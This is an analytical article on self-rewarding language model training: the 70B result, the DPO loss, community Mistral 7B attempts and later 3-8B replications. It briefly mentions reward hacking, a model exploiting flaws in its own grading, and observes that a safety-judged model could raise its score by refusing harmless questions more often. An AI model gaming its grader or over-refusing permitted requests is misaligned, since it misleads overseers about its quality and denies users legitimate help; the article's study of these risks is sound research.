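# Small-model replications of self-rewarding language model training

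## The self-rewarding loop and its 70B result

Self-rewarding training trains a language model using scores it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and is then trained to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The new model then repeats the cycle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, introduced the method. It reported that a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) got better at answering with each round and also got better at grading.

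Developers usually tune a chat model on comparisons that people make between answers. These take time and money to collect, and Yuan and colleagues argued that they may also hold the model to human level. Self-rewarding training removes this bottleneck by having the model grade its own answers. But the human comparisons were also a safeguard, and when the model grades an answer wrongly, nobody corrects the error before the next model learns from it. How much this matters may depend on how good the grader is, and most groups that later took up the method used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

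### The parts of the loop

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers, usually from people, and train the model to assign those answers higher probability. The model sees only good examples, so it gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

A preference pair supplies that signal. It consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so pairs take less effort to collect than demonstrations.

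Self-rewarding training scores answers with a prompted judge, a language model given a question, an answer and a written marking scheme. The literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". Grading is then one more instruction to follow, so the model that wrote the answers can also grade them without extra components.

The last part is the training rule. Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and more laborious procedure. In that procedure developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt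 x, π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for the size of the penalty. The best possible model under these terms is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

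Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one compares two answers to the same prompt. The part that remains is the implicit reward:

r = β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put this quantity into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ(difference in reward), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l the DPO loss is then

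L = −log σ( β[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β[log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] )

averaged over all pairs. At the start the model and its reference are identical, both brackets are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the loss falls to 0.554. No separate reward model appears anywhere, although, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, DPO is still learning a reward model at its core.

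Two properties of this loss matter when the model generates its own labels. The loss uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair that the judge scored almost equally counts as much as a pair it separated by three points. The size of each update also grows with σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)), which is largest where the implicit reward contradicts the label. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes when the labels are reliable, but can concentrate it on the judge's mistakes when they are not, because the formula has no term for wrong labels.

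### One round on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, which they call M0. Supervised fine-tuning on seed data produces M1, a first pass through the self-rewarding loop produces M2, and a second produces M3. Their three iterations include the supervised stage, so the headline result comes from two passes of self-rewarding.

The seed data consists of answering examples and judging examples, both drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers also ranked each other's answers. For the answering examples, Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 English prompts with top-ranked human answers. Each judging example needed an answer followed by a justification and a score, and Open Assistant has none of these. They therefore trained a 70B model on the answering examples alone (their baseline), had it write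 justifications and scores for the ranked human answers, and kept the gradings where the order of the scores agreed with the human ranking. They also discarded some of the gradings with a score of 4, the most common score. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

With M1 in hand, the loop proper begins. New prompts come from a fixed outside source, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which sees eight sample prompts and writes more in the same vein; filters then remove near-duplicates. For each new prompt M1 samples four candidate answers. M1 then reads each candidate together with a marking scheme that adds up points:

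- one point if the answer is relevant and gives some information;
- another if it covers a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, well organized and helpful;
- a fifth if it is tailored to the question, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total score. Because sampled scores vary, M1 grades each candidate three times. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Prompts whose best and worst candidates tie are discarded.

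The running example in Yuan and colleagues' conference slides is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, with four candidate answers. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Three scores | Mean | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts with gravity | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | none |
| B: starts with war | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | rejected |
| C: the moon is a natural satellite | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | none |
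| D: people went to the moon | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | chosen |

The pair (D, B) joins the training set, and A and C are not used. Starting from M1, DPO then makes D more likely and B less likely, while doing the same with pairs from thousands of other prompts. Now suppose instead that the judge gives every candidate three 4s, except that one of C's scores happens to be a 5. C then has a mean of 4.33 and the other three have 4.00, so a single stray point produces a label that counts exactly as much in the loss as the label on D and B. Given how often the 70B model gave a 4, this case is probably not rare.

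The first pass yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues report in the ICML conference version of their paper that the first pass used about 5,000 prompts and the second about 15,000. The share of prompts that produced a usable pair therefore fell from roughly four in five to under half.

Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, by comparing each checkpoint's answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. An outside judge therefore helps choose which version of the model is kept, even though the labels come from the model itself.

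### What the 70B run showed

The main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Judge accuracy in the table is the share of answer pairs in the held-out Open Assistant data that the model ranks in the same order as the human volunteers did. The fourth-round figure appears only in the ICML version.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Mean answer length (characters) | Judge accuracy |
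|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (answering data only) | – | – | 65.1% |
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |
| M4 | 22.97% | – | – |

For comparison, Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B, which used more than a million human annotations, scored 13.87%. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The gain fell to 2.53 points in the fourth round, after earlier gains of 5.44 and 5.06 points, and Yuan and colleagues expected it to level off.

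The main reason for caution is in the length column, where M3's answers are 2.3 times as long as M1's. Automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor in the result. They report only the raw win rate, not the length-controlled version that later researchers prefer, which corrects statistically for this tendency. In a blind comparison, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 that later rounds had a growing advantage over the baseline, but the comparison covered 50 prompts and the annotators were the authors.

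Scores on other tests rose less or fell. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks multi-turn conversations out of ten, the score rose from 6.78 for M1 to 7.25 for M3, mostly through gains in writing, roleplay and similar categories, with little improvement in mathematics and reasoning. On conventional fixed-answer benchmarks, M3 mostly scored lower than M1: 72.35% against 78.14% on ARC-Easy (school science), 49.28% against 53.02% on SIQA (social situations), and 57.70% against 60.27% on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Yuan and colleagues describe these results as roughly level with the baselines and point out that the Open Assistant prompts have little to do with such tasks, which seems a fair explanation. A small model that loses a few points on ARC or GSM8K under self-rewarding is therefore showing the same pattern as the 70B model.

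The paper's most striking claim is that the judge improves without any new judging data, and the evidence for it is a rise in accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7%. The 541 test examples, at an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, cover about 190 prompts and perhaps 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a chance error of about two points. Each step in the rise is smaller than that. Four of the five measures of agreement are at least as high at M3 as at M2, so the trend may well be real, but it is slight. The much larger rise from 65.1% to 78.7% came from the 1,630 judging examples, before the loop started.

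The absolute accuracy is also hard to compare with other studies. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, should be about 0.57 for a judge that gets 78.7% of pairs right and never ties. Yuan and colleagues report 0.253 for M1. Ties are the likely cause of the gap, since scores out of five produce many of them, and the paper's definition of accuracy doesn't specify how they count. A judge with 79% accuracy in another paper may therefore be considerably better or worse than M1.

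Two side experiments help show what drives the gains. In one, Yuan and colleagues dropped preference pairs and fine-tuned on 11,254 of the model's own answers that had scored a perfect five. This did not improve on the baseline, with 29% wins against the baseline's 30%, so the contrast with a rejected answer seems essential. In the other, they ran the whole loop without the judging seed data. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it did, the score was typically 4, so the two passes produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved on the baseline in both passes, but it fell far behind the main run, and the gap widened with the second pass.

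Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the method in a single setting, did no safety evaluation, and did not establish whether the model could learn to exploit flaws in its own grading ("reward hacking"). They leave the effect of using "language models with more or less capabilities" to later research. Neither the latest preprint nor the ICML version, appendices included, contains a run on a smaller model. The smaller models in their comparison table, such as Alpaca 7B, are leaderboard entries, not models trained with the loop. All evidence on self-rewarding at 3 to 8 billion parameters therefore comes from later work.

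### What a faithful replication would hold fixed

A strict test of the method at a smaller size would change only the model. Keeping the judging seed data matters most, given what happened at 70B without it. The scoring prompt is nearly as important. When Yuan and colleagues tried an alternative that described the five grades as a multiple-choice list, the baseline's judge accuracy was 26.6% instead of 65.1%, and its scores correlated negatively with the human rankings. The number of rounds and the metric also have to match, because gains and failures can both take more than one round to appear, and the same model can rise on AlpacaEval while falling on ARC, as happened in the 70B run.

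The justifications in the judging data come from a 70B model, so an 8B model that trains on them learns some of its judging from a larger model. An 8B model that wrote its own justifications would follow the self-rewarding loop more closely but would probably start out worse.

Most studies of small models change at least one of the four items. The closest to the original is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, which includes a self-rewarding baseline on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It uses the judging data of Yuan and colleagues and 20,000 of their prompts. But it starts from a model that has already had full instruction tuning, samples seven candidates and grades each eleven times, makes four passes instead of the original two, and reports the length-controlled win rate. The baseline also departs from plain self-rewarding by picking the shortest answer among those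 with scores near the top. This is a sensible change because, according to the paper, plain best-against-worst selection makes answers longer with every round.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) depart further in *CREAM*. They suggest that prompted grading may only be feasible for models such as Llama 70B, so in their main 7B baseline they drop the scoring prompt and rank candidates by the implicit reward, the same quantity that DPO trains. This works as long as the reference is an earlier model, because a model measured against itself gives every answer an implicit reward of zero. They also take most of their prompts from the training sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic benchmarks, and measure accuracy on those benchmarks. Their study is informative about iterated training on self-made labels, but it is an indirect check on the 70B result because the judge, the prompts and the metric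 all differ.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to mathematical reasoning by having the model judge individual steps, and uses its own seed data for judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the log-probability the model assigns to its answer, log π(y|x), as the reward. This reward could easily favour different answers from a rubric with five criteria, and each additional word can only lower the log-probability.

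When a small model fails to gain from self-rewarding, it usually differs from the 70B run in more than size. Later authors most readily mention the judge. M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before it had labelled any of its own answers. The closest thing to a weaker judge in the original paper is the run without judging data. That run began at 65.1% agreement and still gained, but it had about a seventh as many pairs in its first pass, so the effect of label quality can't be separated from the effect of label quantity. If the judge's accuracy was what mattered, a small model should succeed with a better judge, and a large one should fail with a bad enough judge. Did the 70B result depend on a judge above some level of accuracy, and if so, do models with 3 to 8 billion parameters reach it?

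## Community reproductions on Mistral 7B

Independent developers began trying self-rewarding training on small models within weeks of the paper's release in January 2024. Most of them used Mistral 7B, an open model about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B. Only one attempt has enough documentation to follow step by step. The user community of Oxen.ai, which makes version-control software for datasets, completed one pass of the training loop in that attempt but published no test of whether the model had improved.

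### The Oxen.ai run

Greg Schoeninger described the run on the Oxen.ai blog in *How to train Mistral 7B as a "Self-Rewarding Language Model"* (2024). A community member known as raulc did the training. They wanted to see whether Yuan and colleagues' method would work on a model small enough to train on a single 24 GB Nvidia A10 graphics card. A master script runs the six scripts in order.

The community started with supervised fine-tuning, using the 3,200 highest-scored English examples from Open Assistant to train the model to answer and 1,775 examples built from the same source to train it to judge. The 70B run used about as many of each. The community trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One pass through the 4,975 examples, in batches of 16, comes to about 310 updates and took three to four hours.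 Schoeninger numbers the models from zero, so his M0 corresponds to M1 in the 70B run and his M1 to M2.

Yuan and colleagues had the judge write a justification before giving a score. The Oxen prompt asks for the score first, and the judging examples contain only the score, so the judge picks a number without first working through the criteria in writing. Judge accuracy at 70B was very sensitive to the scoring prompt, so this change probably matters and could make the judge less accurate. The quality of the training scores is also unclear. Open Assistant has no scores on this five-point scale, and Schoeninger doesn't explain how the community produced the scores it used.

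The Oxen prompt also adds a rule that answers score zero if they repeat themselves or aren't concise. This might have kept answers from growing as much as they did at 70B, but the post doesn't report their lengths.

The second script generates new prompts by showing the fine-tuned model eight example prompts at a time and asking for more, until it has 1,000 after removing duplicates. The 70B run used a separate chat model for this step and about five times as many prompts in its first pass. Some of the Oxen examples are poor ones to imitate. One asks for more detail on "the first and second step" of something missing from the prompt, presumably because it was once a follow-up question in a longer conversation. Any answer to such a prompt is a guess, so a judge has little basis for scoring it.

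Sampling four answers to each prompt took about 11 hours, longer than the supervised training. To save time, the community capped answers at 224 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), very roughly 900 characters, which is less than M1's average in the 70B run. If Mistral 7B's answers were about as long as M1's, the cap cut off a large share of them, and DPO then trained the model to prefer some unfinished answers to others.

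The fine-tuned model then graded all these answers. It gave many 4s and 5s, and its scores were less balanced than those in the judging examples. Schoeninger suspects that the judge needed longer training or more trainable parameters. That may be right, but the 70B judge also favoured 4s, so a lenient judge is not evidence that 7 billion parameters are too few. The share of judge outputs with a readable score would be more informative, but the post doesn't report it.

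The fifth script follows the original rule for building preference pairs, matching the highest-scored answer to each prompt with the lowest and dropping ties. This gives at most 1,000 pairs, though Schoeninger doesn't report the number. Even a large number of pairs would not show that the judge was accurate. A judge that ignored the answers and gave a 4 with 80% probability and a 5 otherwise would score all four answers the same on 41% of prompts (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), and the other 59% would yield about 590 pairs with random labels. Yuan and colleagues reduced such noise by averaging three scores per answer, whereas the Oxen post describes only one. The real labels were probably better than random, since Schoeninger found cases where the judge had rejected clearly bad answers. He still calls the data "by no means perfect" and proposes changing the scoring prompt and adding more annotated examples.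 Other community members suggested having the judge rank the answers against each other.

The last script runs DPO on the pairs for a few hours and produces M2. The whole run cost about $30 on Google Colab, a service that rents out computing time. In principle the scripts can start again from M2, but the post describes no second pass. It also contains no benchmark scores, and Schoeninger suggests a test such as MT-Bench as a next step.

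The Oxen run shows that the recipe can be carried out at 7B on modest hardware for very little money. A lightly trained Mistral 7B can write prompts, answer them, and grade the answers in a form that a script can turn into training data. It is still unknown whether the process improves the model, and that improvement is the part of the 70B result that needed replicating.

Evaluating each Oxen model once on AlpacaEval 2.0 would not have required much more work, and it would have been enough to detect a gain as large as the 70B model's in its first pass, since the chance error on a difference between two such models is about 1.7 points. Measuring how much the result depends on the random seed would have required several training runs. The small number of pairs did not necessarily rule out a gain, since about 540 pairs had been enough for some improvement at 70B.

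Judge accuracy would have been even more useful. The community could have had M1 grade a few hundred ranked Open Assistant answers held out from its training, and compared its accuracy with the 70B model's at the same stage. Without that comparison, readers could not have told whether the judge was responsible for even a clear success or failure on AlpacaEval.

### Other code and models

GitHub user schauppi published another implementation, *Self-Rewarding-Language-Models*, which also combines a prompted judge with LoRA. Its configuration file sets the number of passes, prompts per pass and answers per prompt. Users also choose the starting model, so the code isn't tied to Mistral or to a particular model size. The documentation contains no results and doesn't identify any model schauppi trained.

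An account called Xenon1 has also posted four finished models, Voyage, Xenon-2, Xenon-3 and Zenith-7B, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Xenon1 uses the same sentence to describe all four, as versions of Mistral-7B-v0.1 fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with techniques from the self-rewarding paper. At least one predates the Oxen post: *Zenith 7B* (2024), a listing on the model-hosting service Featherless, gives 13 February 2024 as the model's publication date.

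The description is ambiguous because UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains both prompts and answers from various models, with scores from GPT-4. Xenon1 may have taken only the prompts and had Mistral 7B answer them and grade its own answers, which would be self-rewarding training. Or Xenon1 may have trained Mistral 7B on the existing answers and the scores from GPT-4, a much stronger model, which would be ordinary preference training and not a replication.

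The names of the starting models in the Hugging Face files suggest a supervised stage followed by repeated passes of DPO, as in the original method. According to the files for Xenon-2, its training started from a model in a folder called "self_rewarding_models", with a name ending in "sft", the usual abbreviation for supervised fine-tuning. The starting model's name ends in "dpo-1" in the files for Xenon-3 and in "dpo-3" in those accompanying the *Model Card for Zenith-7B*. But Xenon1 could have used the same names for repeated DPO on GPT-4's labels, and the files contain no record of who or what scored the answers.

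Zenith-7B's training log is a further reason for doubt. The loss starts at 1.55, well above DPO's usual 0.693, and falls to about 0.9 over the first hundred steps. The log also contains only the loss, whereas DPO software usually records the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers too. An older reference model could explain the high starting loss, but supervised fine-tuning explains both features more simply. The last stage was therefore probably not a pass of self-rewarding training, whatever happened in earlier stages.

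The starting model also differs from the one on the cards, which list the untuned Mistral-7B-v0.1. All four sets of files point to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Mistral AI had already tuned to follow instructions. A good score for one of these models might therefore come more from Mistral AI's tuning than from anything Xenon1 did, and only a comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could separate the two effects.

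The available scores do not include such a comparison. On the *Model Card for Voyage*, Xenon1 reports an average of 68.5% over five fixed-answer benchmarks, including 61.3% on ARC-Challenge (difficult school science) and 59.6% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). These scores also look unreliable. AlphaNeural, a site that reproduces model cards, lists scores for a related model, Oasis, that match Voyage's to six decimal places on four of the five benchmarks. Two separately trained models would hardly ever agree that closely, but Oasis's different MMLU score, 64.0%, suggests that they are not the same model under two names. Someone probably copied part of one table into the other.

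Zenith-7B at least has scores from an outside evaluation, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Its model card on the site lists 77.82% on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and 12.05% on GSM8K. Oasis supposedly scores 74.1% on GSM8K, even though the two models have the same description. Training may have lowered Zenith-7B's GSM8K score, but it is impossible to tell without the starting model's score under the same conditions.

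| Attempt | Starting model | Source of rewards | Passes of the loop | Metric and outcome | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxen.ai | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | the model's own prompted scores | 1 | none | any evaluation, judge accuracy, number of pairs |
| schauppi | user's choice | the model's own prompted scores | user's choice | none | a documented run |
| Voyage | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | unknown | unknown | five-benchmark average of 68.5%, of doubtful reliability | baseline, judging procedure |
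| Xenon-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 after a supervised stage | unknown | possibly 1 | none | any evaluation, judging procedure |
| Xenon-3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 after "dpo-1" | unknown | possibly 2 | none | any evaluation, judging procedure |
| Zenith-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 after "dpo-3" | unknown | possibly 3 | Winogrande 77.82%, GSM8K 12.05% | baseline, judging procedure |

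## Plain self-rewarding rerun on 3B to 8B models in later papers

Most of the measured results at 3 to 8 billion parameters come from researchers trying to improve self-rewarding training. They ran the plain loop as a baseline for their own methods and reported scores from before and after training, which the Mistral 7B attempts of early 2024 lacked. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on science, common-sense and arithmetic questions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied how manipulated training prompts can derail the loop. They also ran it on ordinary prompts, and the table includes only those runs. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is the closest of these to the 70B recipe.

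In the table, M1 is the model before its first pass through the self-rewarding loop, and each later number adds one pass. Zhu and colleagues don't describe any supervised training on seed data, so their starting models take the place of M1.

| Source | Model | Source of rewards | Metric | Scores by round | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | implicit reward | mean accuracy, five benchmarks | M1 49.35, M2 48.00, M3 40.08 | −9.27 |
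| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, chat version | implicit reward | same | M1 80.24, M2 80.99, M3 80.71, M4 79.32, M5 75.55, M6 68.59 | −11.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, base version | implicit reward | same | M1 34.52, M2 33.62, M3 35.55 | +1.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | prompted judge, safe or unsafe | safe answers, marked by GPT-5 | M1 88.6, M4 45.4 | −43.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | same | same | M1 89.9, M4 92.2 | +2.3 |
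| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | same | same | M1 86.6, M2 88.8, M3 89.8, M4 90.1 | +3.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | prompted judge, right or wrong | MMLU-Pro, marked by GPT-5 | M1 62.4, M4 69.6 | +7.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | same | ARC-Challenge, marked by GPT-5 | M1 32.2, M4 34.6 | +2.4 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | prompted judge, score out of five | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | M1 25.47, M2 26.93, M3 30.38, M4 34.87, M5 35.49 | +10.02 |

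### Runs that gained

The best result for a small model is the ten-point rise on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is less confounded by answer length than the 70B result. The 70B model's answers more than doubled in length over two passes, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from length alone. The 8B model's answers averaged 1,943 characters at M1 and 2,005 at M5, and its raw win rate rose from 25.10% to 35.37%, about as much as its length-controlled win rate. The gains also tailed off in a familiar way, with the fourth pass adding only 0.62 points after 4.49 in the third.

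The small model improved more slowly. Its raw win rate rose by 4.67 points in the first two passes, compared with 10.50 points for the 70B model. However, the 70B model started from a much lower score, and its answers grew longer, which helped raise its win rate.

This baseline isn't quite the plain loop, because it has a rule that favours short answers and uses the longest low-scoring candidate as the rejected answer. The Meta team calls the rule essential for raising the length-controlled win rate, so a strictly plain run would probably have gained less on that measure. The baseline's judging examples also came from the 70B work. With those qualifications, the run shows that an 8B model can improve for several rounds on labels it gives itself.

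Zhu and colleagues found smaller gains in a narrower task. They had each model write five answers to each question from SafeRLHF, a public dataset for training models to handle harmful requests, and grade every answer as safe or unsafe. They then used DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs for one epoch (one run through the data), and ran this cycle three times. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to evaluate the answers, but not to label training data. Llama-3.1-8B and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family improved. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2.2 points in the first cycle, 1.0 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and Qwen3-4B ended at about 96.6%.

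These models had little room to improve, since close to nine in ten of their answers were already safe. The marking scheme requires a direct refusal of a harmful request, but an answer to a harmless question only has to be ethical and free of dangerous information, so refusing to answer it would also pass. A model could therefore raise its score by refusing more often, and the safety score alone wouldn't show whether it had become better at judging which requests to refuse. Judging whether an answer is safe is probably also easier than scoring its general helpfulness out of five, so success here doesn't show that a 7B model can do the grading that Yuan and colleagues had their model do.

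The gain on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options each, is more impressive. Qwen3-4B rose from 62.4% to 69.6% by judging only whether its own answers were correct. Zhu and colleagues held back a fifth of the questions, roughly 2,400, for testing. With that many questions, the chance error on the difference is about 1.4 points, well below the 7.2-point gain. The gain on ARC-Challenge is only slightly larger than its chance error of about two points.

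The ARC-Challenge scores are also oddly low. ARC-Challenge is normally the easier of the two tests, yet Qwen3-4B scores about half as much on it as on the other. Perhaps the model had to answer without seeing the options. These scores aren't comparable with the ARC scores that Wang and colleagues report, which are around 80% for a Llama model of an earlier generation.

The Llama models did worse on the knowledge questions. Zhu and colleagues call them "substantially more brittle" and report that the models' verdicts on their own MMLU-Pro answers drifted away from GPT-5's even on unaltered prompts. Llama-3.1-8B is one of these models, so a model can improve on safety through the self-rewarding loop while becoming a less reliable judge of exam answers.

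### Runs that fell

Llama-3.2-3B had the worst collapse, with its share of safe answers falling in every pass, from 88.6% to 45.4%. It started only 1.3 points behind Llama-3.1-8B, which improved under the same procedure, so the quality of the first answers can't explain the difference. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-4B is only slightly larger and did well. But Llama-3.2-3B was a poorer judge of its own answers from the start.

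In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B had the steepest early decline, losing 1.35 points in the first pass and 7.92 in the second. It declined even though most of its 21,000 training prompts came from the training portions of the test benchmarks (without the answers), which should have helped it.

The losses varied widely by benchmark. Between M1 and M3, Llama-2-7B dropped 13.9 points on ARC-Easy, 14.0 on ARC-Challenge and 14.0 on OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions, but only 2.7 on SIQA and 1.7 on GSM8K. Three nearly equal drops on tests with the same four-option format suggest a common cause, which may have little to do with science. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the model's final answer is identical to the reference. A model that starts to ramble, or stops giving its choice in the expected form, loses points even when it picks the right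 option.

After supervised training, the base version of Llama-3-8B solved 51% of the GSM8K problems but got only 31% on ARC-Easy, barely better than guessing. A model that can solve arithmetic word problems surely knows more primary-school science than that, so the low score shows how much the form of an answer can matter.

The chat version of Llama-3-8B took longer to decline. It gained 0.75 points in the first pass, then lost 0.28, 1.39, 3.77 and 6.96 points in the next four. By M6 it scored lower than M1 on all five benchmarks, with drops ranging from 8 points on ARC-Challenge to 19 on GSM8K. The growing losses are consistent with each round of bad labels making the next round worse.

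Reused prompts may be a simpler contributing cause of the late decline. Wang and colleagues list about 9,590 training prompts for each pass of their own method. If the baseline used the same number, five passes needed about 48,000 prompts from a pool of 21,000, so the later passes must have reused many of them. Training repeatedly on the same prompts can damage a model even when the labels are good. A run with fresh prompts in every pass would show how much of the decline comes from the labels.

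### Rewards, metrics and the number of passes

The runs in the table differ so much, starting with the source of the rewards, that the roughly even split between gains and losses doesn't mean the method works about half the time at this size.

All the figures from Wang and colleagues in the table use the implicit reward, with M0 as the reference model. In the first pass, the current model is M1, which differs from M0 only by supervised training on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples. The reward therefore measures how much that training raised the probability of an answer. For example, if it raised the log-probability of a short correct answer to an arithmetic problem by 1 and that of a chatty wrong answer by 3, the chatty answer would become the chosen one. The reference remains M0 in later passes, so answers that the first pass made more likely start the second with a higher reward.

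Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss converges when labelling and training alternate in this way, provided each training step finds the best model for the current labels. This loss measures how well the model fits its seed data and its own labels, so it can converge while accuracy on real questions falls.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a prompted judge with the implicit reward within one model in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B-v0.3, a later version of the model that the Oxen.ai community used, on 5,000 examples from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, the smaller LIMA dataset and 2,000 judging examples. They then ran plain self-rewarding for three passes with 4,000 Alpaca prompts in each, once with the prompted judge and once with the implicit reward, as baselines for a method that combines the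 two.

In the run with the prompted judge, the two rewards disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round and on 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training on one reward therefore uses largely different labels from training on the other, so the failure of Llama-2-7B with the implicit reward is little evidence of how it would have done with a prompted judge. It might well have done no better, since the prompted variant that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama-3 did worse than the implicit one.

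The choice of metric matters as much. Wang and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-3-8B, as did the Meta team. After three passes, Wang's model had lost 0.9 points of exact-match accuracy, while Meta's had gained 9.4 points in AlpacaEval win rate. A single model can lose accuracy and gain win rate, as happened at 70B, because exact match checks only whether the final answer is correct. AlpacaEval's win rate is how often GPT-4 judges the model's answer to be the better one.

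The 70B study and Wang and colleagues' study share several benchmarks, three of which allow a rough comparison of the changes from M1 to M3.

| Model | ARC-Easy | SIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −5.8 | −3.7 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat version | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | −13.9 | −2.7 | −1.7 |

On these three tests, Llama-3-8B's accuracy held up better over two passes than the 70B model's did. Llama-2-7B did clearly worse than the 70B model only on ARC-Easy, although its losses on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which the table omits, were just as large. The comparison favors the small models because they trained on prompts from these benchmarks. Still, a drop in accuracy is not enough to call a replication failed, because accuracy also dropped in the original experiment. Testing whether the 70B result carries over to Llama-2-7B would require running Llama-2-7B's M1,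 M2 and M3 through AlpacaEval.

Self-rewarding training on Llama-3-8B looks like a mild success after two passes and a severe failure after five. The main 70B run ended after two passes, at M3, so it is unknown how that model would have performed at M6. A decline by the fourth pass isn't inevitable, though, since the Meta baseline's win rate was at its highest then.

Newer base models did not always hold up better. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, lost accuracy immediately, as did the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the same paper, while the newer Llama-3-8B held its accuracy for two passes. But Llama-3.2-3B, which is newer still, had the worst collapse of all. Low starting accuracy does not explain why Llama-2-7B did worse than Llama-3-8B, because the base version of Llama-3-8B started with a lower score and did not collapse. Newer models are usually better at following instructions, including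 grading instructions, so a model's age may partly reflect how well it judges responses.

### Baselines run by proponents of a repair

Each of these four papers proposes a fix to self-rewarding training, and a fix looks better next to a weak baseline. The baselines could be weak without any bad faith. Researchers know their own method best and spend the most time getting it to work, and a paper whose baseline needed no fix would be hard to publish.

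Wang and colleagues, for example, tried ten penalty strengths for one modified version of the loop and five fixed settings for another, but their main results include the plain loop at only one setting. In an appendix, they varied the weight on the plain loop's DPO loss on Llama-3-8B. The best variant reached 81.32 at M3, against 80.71 for the standard baseline, so using the standard weight lowered the baseline only slightly over two passes. They report no such check for Llama-2-7B, where tuning could have mattered far more. However, the same training settings raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy when an outside reward model supplied the labels, which makes badly chosen settings a less likely explanation for the collapse.

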